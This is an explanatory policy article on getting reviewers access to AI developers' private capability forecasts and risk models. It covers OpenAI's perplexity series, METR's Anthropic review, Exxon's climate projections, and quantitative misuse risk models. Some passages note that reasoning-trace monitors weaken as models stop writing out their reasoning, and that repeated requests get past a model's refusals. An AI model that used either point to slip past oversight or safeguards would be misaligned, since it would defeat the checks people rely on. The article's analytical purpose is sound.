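# Outside access to AI developers' unpublished capability forecasts and risk models before regulation

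## What developers keep unpublished and why outsiders ask to see it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, try to predict what their next systems will be able to do and how much harm they could cause. They publish some of these predictions, usually in documents released with a new system, but keep much of the underlying data and reasoning private. A few outside organisations have read some of the internal material, mostly because a company agreed to show it to them.

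Newcomers tend to run three things together here, partly because engineers use the word "model" for two of them:

- An AI model is the trained system itself, the thing that answers questions or writes code.
- A capability forecast is a developer's prediction of what its future AI models will be able to do, and when, together with the data, the curve and the assumptions that produce the prediction.
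- A risk model is a chain of estimates that leads from an AI model's abilities and safeguards to the likelihood and size of some harm.

A developer can sell an AI model to millions of people and show nobody the forecast that preceded it.

Capability forecasts often start from a capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The developer plots the scores of AI models from different years, fits a line and extends it. Anthropic publishes scores on its own index, but outsiders have had to guess what the index contains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos model looked like about six months of progress in two on the company's index, while outside estimates on a similar index from the research group Epoch put it on the existing trend. Todd could not get a clear explanation for the difference.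 The best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks that an AI carries out over many steps. Extending the two trends produces different forecasts, and a reader without the list of tests has little basis for choosing between them.

Developers also keep the test scores of unreleased AI models internal, and including those scores can change estimates of how much progress has sped up. Anthropic reported in its published document for Haiku 5.5 that the company's progress had sped up 1.7 times. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, got 1.9 when it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Developers do sometimes publish data that can be used in forecasts, as OpenAI did with data on perplexity, a measure of how well an AI model predicts text.

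One risk model, for example, concerns the danger that AI might automate AI research. This could speed up development so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic addressed this danger in a February 2026 risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its AI models pose. The public can read the argument and a summary of the results. The nonprofit METR listed the underlying evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*: internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use AI models. Readers of the public version learn roughly how the survey came out but have to take the survey itself on trust. Any premise that the conclusion depends on and that these readers cannot see is a hidden assumption.

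Developers sometimes leave their uncertainty out of what they publish. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was compatible with the private estimate but much more confident, and a legislator might plan differently around a firm "less than two" than around an uncertain "roughly two".

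### Access before regulation

"Before regulation" means the period before any law gives outsiders a full right to examine this material. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 and various state, federal and European rules cover parts of it, but a reviewer (any outside person or body that receives non-public material in order to judge it) still gets access mostly by agreement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic invited METR to study its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks, and showed METR forecasts for the metrics of future AI models, among other things. Earlier in 2026, METR had used the most capable internal AI models of four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had seen some non-public information about them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

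Written promises also leave much of the choice with the developer. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency about how they assess and manage risk, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) examined how to apply that wording before a training run starts, and pointed out that disclosure would take little effort because the companies already hold the information. They know when and where they will train and with how much computing power, and they should have a prediction of what the training will produce in order to keep their other promises.

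Lawmakers need this material to decide whether to write rules and what those rules should be, yet they know less than the companies they would regulate. A law compelling disclosure is the obvious remedy, but drafting a good one requires some of the knowledge that lawmakers lack: what material exists, which parts matter, and which parts would be dangerous to release.

AI company insiders and outside researchers give similar accounts of how little outsiders know about AI development. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported the main points of a June 2024 letter by current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share risk information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted the governance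 researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argued that deliberate regulation "is simply impossible" when the public and even many experts do not know what companies are building. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens inside the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

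The nonprofit METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing at release works for a car or a toy, which is dangerous mainly when customers use it, but would come too late for these risks. METR therefore asked developers to forecast abilities in advance and to avoid building AI models that their safeguards could not handle. Forecasts also give others time to prepare. Belfield's examples include police forces, schools and retraining services, which could all prepare better with some warning than if they first heard from a company blog post on the day of release.

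Voluntary access helps with this, but it is biased because the developers with the most alarming forecasts or the sloppiest risk models have the least reason to let outsiders see them.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

The best-documented case of a company that had good forecasts but publicly cast doubt on the subject comes from the oil industry. In 2015, journalists uncovered internal memos in which Exxon scientists had warned their managers about global warming since the late 1970s. Historians then studied the wording of those documents. The first systematic check of the numerical projections was *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023).

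Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for projections of temperature over time. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from climate models that company scientists had built or run themselves, typically with academic partners. The team compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest.

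They made the comparison in two ways. One simply set projected warming per decade against observed warming per decade. But a projection can miss because its authors misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit, even if they understood the climate perfectly. So the second measure divides the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause, and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

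iTCR = F₂ₓ × (ΔT / ΔF)

Here iTCR is the "implied transient climate response", ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. Similarly, a capability forecast can fail because the developer bought more computing power than it had assumed or because the curve itself was wrong, and a reviewer has to work out which.

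Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval of the difference between projection and observation included zero. Of the 16 projections, 10 passed by the simple measure and 12 by the forcing measure. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, gives 10 of 12 and 9 of 12 respectively. These four results produce the headline range of 63 to 83%. Of the six projections that failed by the simple measure, two forecast too much warming and four too little. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On a "skill score", where 100% means perfect agreement and zero means no better than predicting no change, the company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%.

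Exxon's public statements differed from its internal projections. A graph in a 1982 internal briefing, which Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers, projected 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because "the models simply are not that good". Company scientists estimated between 1979 and 1985 that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced detection in 1995. In 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role. Yet the uncertainty in its own projections was about 21%, close to the 16% in independent scientists' projections, and small enough to rule out zero human-caused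 warming.

ExxonMobil rejects this reading. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Michigan Public (2023) that the company's understanding had developed alongside that of the wider scientific community, and that critics had recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. The company also points to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers that it made public, as Scientific American reported, and to a New York court case over its statements to investors, which it won in 2019. Two of the *Science* study's three authors have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. None of this changes the study's calculations, which use documents that anyone can consult. ExxonMobil's point about published papers does have some force, because five of the twelve documents were public and independent scientists were making equally good projections. The public mostly had the science, but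 did not know that the company's own scientists agreed with it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, argued that outside assessment of the oil companies' research could have given decision-makers better evidence. It argued that AI developers likewise have the fullest information about what their models can do and what could go wrong. In both industries, a company studies the dangers of a product it profits from, other people would bear much of the damage, and outsiders cannot easily check what the company says about its findings.

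The comparison with oil companies fails on motive. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the oil companies' motives, and some developers have warned publicly about the risks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, which an oil company would have been unlikely to do in 1990.

The comparison with ExxonMobil is also limited because outsiders seem able to work out less about AI on their own. ExxonMobil knew as much as academic scientists, but outside researchers today have no access to the unreleased AI models on which the newest points of a developer's curve depend, so there may be no independent forecast of equal quality to compare with the company's. The check on ExxonMobil also came four decades after the first memo, and a legislator who has to decide about AI within a year or two can't wait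 that long. However, AI developers have a better case for secrecy than ExxonMobil had, because their material may itself be dangerous, while publishing a temperature curve would not have given anyone a weapon.

### Why developers keep the material secret

Competition is the most obvious reason developers keep forecasts unpublished. Belfield notes that training dates, computing power and expected abilities could give rivals insight into a company's costs, performance and release plans. A rival that knew those plans could time its own release to spoil the company's.

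Developers also worry that publishing this material could speed up the whole field. After METR's 11-week study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said that releasing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is reasonable, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest, so an outsider who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction.

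Some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of a data centre's defences would show attackers where to look, and a description of how an AI model helps with a weapon could help someone build it. In its reply to the 2024 employees' letter, OpenAI stressed the danger of disclosures that benefit malicious actors, and cited countries that want to overtake the United States in AI. METR wants more openness but partly agrees. It compares dangerous abilities to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce immediately.

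Fear of lawsuits is another reason to keep forecasts unpublished. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data would give evidence to copyright holders, and a written forecast of harm could hurt a company more. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and another oil company in 2018 over allegedly deceptive marketing and the costs of climate change, in one of dozens of such suits by states and local governments, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026 and will not rule for several months, as KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported. Such suits might lead company lawyers to advise engineers to write less down. Bommasani and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from tobacco, where secrecy ended in a settlement that cost the companies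 an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. They think careful developers would reduce their legal exposure by disclosing their safety practices and letting outsiders verify them.

These are mainly reasons not to publish, and they are weaker reasons against showing the material to a few people under strict conditions, as the Seoul signatories accepted when they wrote of trusted actors. The practical work is therefore to settle the conditions, and it has a natural order. A reviewer first asks for the capability forecast, because a risk model depends on what abilities are expected, and then for the risk model and its assumptions. The reviewer and developer next agree how deep the access will go and how to protect secrets and hazardous details during the work. They must do this before the reviewer can test the confidential AI model, check the developer's written risk report against the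 evidence, or measure progress from internal data as METR did at Anthropic. They must also agree what the reviewer may publish, preferably before anyone has seen the findings. Every step also raises the questions of who grants the access, who pays for it, and how much of this a law should eventually remove from the developer's control.

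## Asking for a capability forecast and the assumptions behind it

To make a capability forecast, a developer picks a measure of ability, collects its AI models' past scores, fits a curve to them, extends the curve according to its plans for computing power and research, and judges what a model with the forecast score could do. Choices in this process can move the predicted date by years.

The most detailed public example is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which OpenAI released on 22 November 2026 with internal measurements going back to 2022. Pachocki admitted that competitors would learn from the numbers where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The essay is only part of a forecast because it leaves out the curve and the planned inputs, but it is still the best material available for working out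 what to ask.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

Most of what an AI model can do starts in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

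OpenAI's test text was code from its own internal codebase that it had kept out of training, which Hindustan Times described as a fixed snapshot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 listed the values and the abilities marked on the chart in 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026):

| Date | AI model | Log-perplexity | Ability marked on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
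| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better when it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o / o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 / 5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex / 5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
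| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal AI model | 0.732 | |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. The internal AI model is 0.032 above that range, less than the drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, released two months apart.

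Pachocki asked developers to agree on how to evaluate such AI models, how to probe the arguments for their safety, and what to disclose before anyone first uses one. He also proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. His example was a successor to today's main method, in which monitors read the reasoning that an AI model writes down before it answers. OpenAI had reported on 10 November that AI models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞, so this method will probably get weaker. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS pointed out, and did not say who would verify the numbers.

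He conceded four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest value it can reach.

Each of these is also a place where an assumption can hide in a forecast.

### The measure

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If an AI model's total error on a file is 900 and the tokeniser cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.90. If a new tokeniser cuts the same file into 950 larger tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the score rises to about 0.95 and the model looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, passed on a concern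 that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the change could have hidden some progress between 2023 and 2025.

One remedy is to divide the total error by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said developers may need to do this. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its own model only because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

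The choice of text matters too. Pachocki notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A developer could similarly add more code to its training data and make its AI model better at predicting code without making it much better at anything else. The date of the snapshot is also unknown. If it is recent, AI may have written much of the code, which newer models may predict more easily for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

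This measure barely captures some abilities. GPT-4o and o1 share a point on OpenAI's chart, although o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model and much better at mathematics. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning. A forecast based on log-perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

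The main alternatives also have hidden assumptions. With a capability index, the developer chooses the tests, their weights and how to place easy and hard tests on one scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares such an index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the scale, because stretching its upper part would make the same results look like faster progress. The essay also suggests that an acceleration in 2024, seen in both Epoch's index and METR's measure of task length, may come from a flaw that the two measures share, so agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

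METR's measure is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR gives the AI model tasks of known length, records each success and failure, and fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the AI model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve and the choice of tasks are both assumptions, and a reviewer should ask for them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the assumed curve largely determines the result, so an AI model that solves even one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. The essay adds that METR mainly plots AI models it expects to push the frontier, and that developers train for these kinds of tasks. It somewhat overstates how closely the method ties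 results to the trend, since CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* showed several AI models of 2025 reaching their task lengths one to three months ahead of METR's trend, in which the length doubles every seven months.

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast because AI models can get close to the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. A legislator would learn little from a forecast of next year's score on any of these.

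Whatever the measure, the reviewer should ask for enough detail to recompute one past score. For log-perplexity, this means the tokeniser, the origin and date of the text, and the checks that kept the text out of the training data. For task scores, it also means how long the AI model could think. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed results at several levels of reasoning effort, and a reviewer could ask for past AI models' results in the same form.

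### The past data

In August 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on OpenAI's chart, where log-perplexity had fallen by 0.020 in 29 months. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about sixteen years to reach 0.761, but it took fifteen months. Ending the line at GPT-4.5 instead would have given a forecast of about six years.

The choice of starting point still matters for anyone extending the series today. A line from GPT-5.2 to the internal AI model reaches 0.70 in a little over two months, while a line from GPT-3.5 to the same model takes about seven months. Neither is obviously right, and readers can't tell which line a forecaster used if the forecast gives only a date.

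Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reported this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test text seems unlikely to explain the pattern by itself, because every model was tested on the same text and the score fell eight times in a row. A gradual shift in training data towards code like OpenAI's own would be a more plausible artefact, and OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

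The chart's dates can also mislead, because its horizontal axis mixes release dates with evaluation dates. GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal AI model both appear in November 2026, although GPT-6.2 Astra was ready for customers and the internal model may be months from release. When a developer plots released AI models by release date and an unreleased one by evaluation date, progress at the end of the curve looks faster than it was.

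Outsiders also see only the AI models that a company decides to show. In late 2024 many of them thought gains from pretraining were slowing, partly because Anthropic and Google were releasing small models and no large new ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported two explanations for the absence of Anthropic's large Claude 3.5 Opus. News reports described large training runs as disappointing, while the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Opus had trained well and that Anthropic was using it internally to improve a smaller model. These explanations imply opposite forecasts, and Anthropic's records could have shown which was right. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every large training run, including failed and unreleased ones, with the date each run finished.

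### The fitted curve

Researchers often describe the relation between computing power and log-perplexity (which they also call "loss") with this formula:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of an AI model trained with an amount of computing power C. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is the loss above the floor when C is 1. The exponent a sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as C grows, with each tenfold increase in C multiplying that loss by 10^(−a).

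A hypothetical developer has two data points, a loss of 0.90 at 1 unit of computing power and a loss of 0.80 at 10 units. It wants to know when the loss will reach 0.70.

If the floor is zero, the starting excess is 0.90, so A = 0.90. Ten times the computing power reduces the excess to 0.80, which is 0.889 of the original, so a is about 0.051. Solving 0.90·C^(−0.051) = 0.70 with the unrounded exponent gives C ≈ 136.

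Now suppose the floor is 0.6. The excess is only 0.30 at the start and 0.20 after a tenfold increase, so A = 0.30 and a ≈ 0.176. To reach a loss of 0.70, the developer has to cut the excess to 0.10, a third of its original size, which takes C ≈ 512.

Both curves pass exactly through both points, yet one answer is nearly four times the other. If the floor is 0.70 or higher, the developer never reaches the target. Two points cannot determine the curve, because the formula has three unknowns. A third measurement at 100 units would help, because the first curve predicts a loss of 0.711 there and the second predicts 0.733. But this difference is about the same as the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the measurement error would have to be considerably smaller than that.

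Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the floor for its own test text. He adds that near the floor, progress will appear to slow while smaller gains represent larger leaps in intelligence. A shared limit based on perplexity would have to allow for this, since a drop of 0.02 could be harmless at one point on the curve and very significant at another.

Outsiders can't fit the formula to OpenAI's series because the chart plots loss against dates, not training computation. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. A reviewer should request that version, the developer's fitted values for E, A and a, their margins of error, and any other curves the developer tried and rejected. With the raw points, the reviewer can refit the curve assuming several different floors and see how much the date changes.

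### Planned inputs

The formula gives the amount of computing power needed, and the date depends on how quickly the developer plans to reach that amount. If the invented developer increases its computing power tenfold every year, it would reach a loss of 0.70 about 14 months after its second measurement under one floor and about 21 months after it under the other. If the tenfold increase takes two years instead, both waits double.

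The plan also relies on better training methods, which get more out of each chip. Forecasters usually count this as extra computing power. The 13.6-fold increase that takes the developer from 10 units to 136 could come from 13.6 times as much computation, or from about 4.5 times as much with methods three times as efficient. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Outsiders know least about this part, because satellite photographs can show new data centres but not new algorithms.

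Recent growth may be a poor guide to future growth. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and predicts that some of the conditions behind that growth will fade. METR's Joel Becker said in a 2025 talk that surprises were possible in both directions, according to notes from AI Engineer. Slower growth in inputs could flatten the trend in task length, and a major new design or AI that improves its own software could steepen it. A developer that extends the current trend in a straight line is assuming that these effects will roughly cancel out or that neither will happen.

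The plan should list AI's contribution to its own development separately. OpenAI staff who worked on pretraining said people had supplied all the important ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some staff had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding system, Codex, and some credited Codex with a key insight, according to 日本時事新聞, which cited a separate OpenAI document. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of such advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. If a forecast includes such an avalanche, the reviewer should ask to see the forecast without it.

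These are the details developers guard most closely. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that even in the 11-week study at Anthropic that produced METR's estimate of a doubled pace of research, Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divided computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer. METR also had to leave Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms out of the public report. A reviewer who cannot get exact plans could ask for ranges, such as whether computing power for training will grow less than threefold, three- to tenfold or more than tenfold over the next year. Ranges would reveal much less to competitors but still expose a forecast that depends on an implausible plan.

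### From a score to an ability

A legislator wants to know whether an AI model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 could break into a power grid or run a laboratory. Predicting such abilities from the score is the weakest part of the forecast. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI added the ability labels to its chart afterwards.

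Pachocki's best evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its AI models open problems for more than a year, and "groundbreaking results" began when it switched to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. As Mowshowitz notes, this does not show that the lower score caused the jump, because many things about AI models were improving at once. The chart also has an awkward case in GPT-4.5, which scored 0.876 in February 2025, almost the same as the 0.871 of the AI models that OpenAI labelled useful programmers a year later. Either a difference of 0.005 greatly changes what a model can do, or much of the programming ability came from later training.

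The chart's Millennium Prize label raises a similar problem. It puts a prize solution next to GPT-6.2 Astra without saying which prize problem was solved. The label may refer to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved that problem using about 10,000 AI agents and an internal model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If so, the ability depended partly on thousands of agents working together, and log-perplexity doesn't reflect how much computing power a developer uses to run a model after training.

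Such doubts are old. A commenter in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* wrote that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test text. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki would accept much of this, since he argues only that falling perplexity tends to bring new abilities of some kind. That is a good reason to watch perplexity and perhaps to slow down as it falls, but a reviewer assessing a specific danger needs more. The most useful request is for any predictions staff wrote down, before training an AI model, about which abilities it would have, along with the later test results. It would also be useful to learn that no such predictions exist.

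### What to request

Outsiders can copy OpenAI's 14 values and extend them, but they can't confirm that the code stayed out of training, rerun the measurement on the older AI models, or find out how much computing power each point took. They also can't tell whether the window of 0.68 to 0.70 came from a calculation or from Pachocki's judgement. Most other developers have published no such series. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains equivalent scores for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should publish them but notes that securities law may make this difficult until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

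A reviewer could start with the following requests, roughly in order of how little they cost the developer:

1. The current forecast as staff use it, with its date, its range of uncertainty and the name of someone who can answer questions about it.
2. Earlier versions of the forecast, unedited, so that the reviewer can compare them with what happened.
3. A definition of the measure that is complete enough to recompute one past score.
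4. The scores of all large training runs, including unreleased and abandoned ones, with completion dates and computing power.
5. The fitted curve, its parameters and the alternatives that staff rejected, with the result recalculated for a higher and a lower floor.
6. Planned growth in computing power, efficiency and AI's share of the research, as ranges if necessary.
7. Written predictions of specific abilities, and the test results that would show them to be wrong.

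## Asking for a risk model and the assumptions behind it

A capability forecast predicts what an AI model will be able to do, and a risk model uses that prediction to estimate how much harm might follow. Many of the numbers in a risk model are about attackers and victims, so even the developer may be guessing at them.

The safety frameworks that developers publish mostly don't estimate risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that they instead set thresholds for abilities and attach safeguards to each threshold. A reader can learn that an AI model falls below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and still not know how many extra attacks the developer expects.

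### The links in the chain

When the danger is that people will misuse an AI model, the risk model needs six estimates:

1. **Who might cause harm.** The developer estimates how many people or groups have the motive and the means.
2. **How often they try.** This is usually a number of attempts per year.
3. **How likely they are to succeed without AI.** This is the baseline, and it matters because the developer is only responsible for what its AI model adds.
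4. **How much AI helps.** Researchers call this "uplift". It can raise the chance of success, but also the number of attempts or the damage from each one.
5. **What safeguards stop.** Examples are refusals, monitoring and account bans.
6. **How large the harm is.** The unit might be money or lives.

If AI affects only the chance of success, the added harm per year is:

Added harm = N × p × (u − 1) × (1 − s) × H

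N is the number of attempts per year by all attackers together, p is the baseline chance of success, u is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, s is the share of AI's help that safeguards stop, and H is the harm from one success.

Suppose attackers attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year and 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI. That is 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. An AI model without safeguards triples the chance of success to 0.3%, which adds 20 × 0.2% = 0.04 successes a year. If safeguards stop 90% of this help, the model adds 0.004 successes a year, and if they stop 50%, it adds 0.02.

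Suppose the developer has promised to keep the added risk below 0.01. It keeps that promise only if safeguards stop more than 75% of the help, so 90% would be enough but 50% would not. If a public summary gave every other number but described the safeguards only as "strong", readers could not tell whether the developer had kept its promise.

Even the 90% figure could mislead. It may come from a test in which the developer's AI model refused 90% of harmful requests, but an attacker can ask more than once. If each request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once. The safeguards would then stop only 35% of the help, and the added risk would be 0.026, well over the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask what the percentage measures and how persistent the testers were.

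The calculation also assumes that AI does not lead more people to try. With safeguards that stop 90% of the help, each attempt has a 0.12% chance of success. If attempts rise from 20 to 25 a year, expected successes rise to 0.03 a year. The five extra attempts bring the added risk to the limit of 0.01, mostly because each would have some chance of success even without AI.

### A published risk model for cyberattacks

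*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) contains nine risk models of this kind. Murray and several co-authors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. The models cover scenarios ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments, and each one combines the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

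To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into stages. The attacker has to pass all of them, so the risk model multiplies together the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker passed the one before. A little help at every stage can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. For example, an attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages succeeds 33% of the time, and raising each chance to 90% increases the total to 59%.

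The team estimated the baseline from police and industry data, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. Estimating how much AI helps attackers was harder because no data connect an AI model's test scores to the success of real attacks. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks and estimated how each number in the risk model would change if an AI model could solve them. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. One scenario can require 50 estimates from each expert, so the team used this process only for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

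The AI models of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Human experts and an AI estimator both assessed the ransomware scenario. The AI estimator's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the AI estimator's. Anyone who saw only the final figure for one of the other eight scenarios would not know that human experts might have given a much higher one.

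The published working also shows some odd results, including two scenarios in which AI's help appeared to reduce the risk. The team thinks this was partly because the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

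Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their risk model. They assumed that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. This sets s to zero in the formula above. They also left out any improvement in defences, although companies can use AI to protect themselves too. Both choices raise the estimate. A developer could account for safeguards by using its own records of attempts to get past them, which outsiders do not have.

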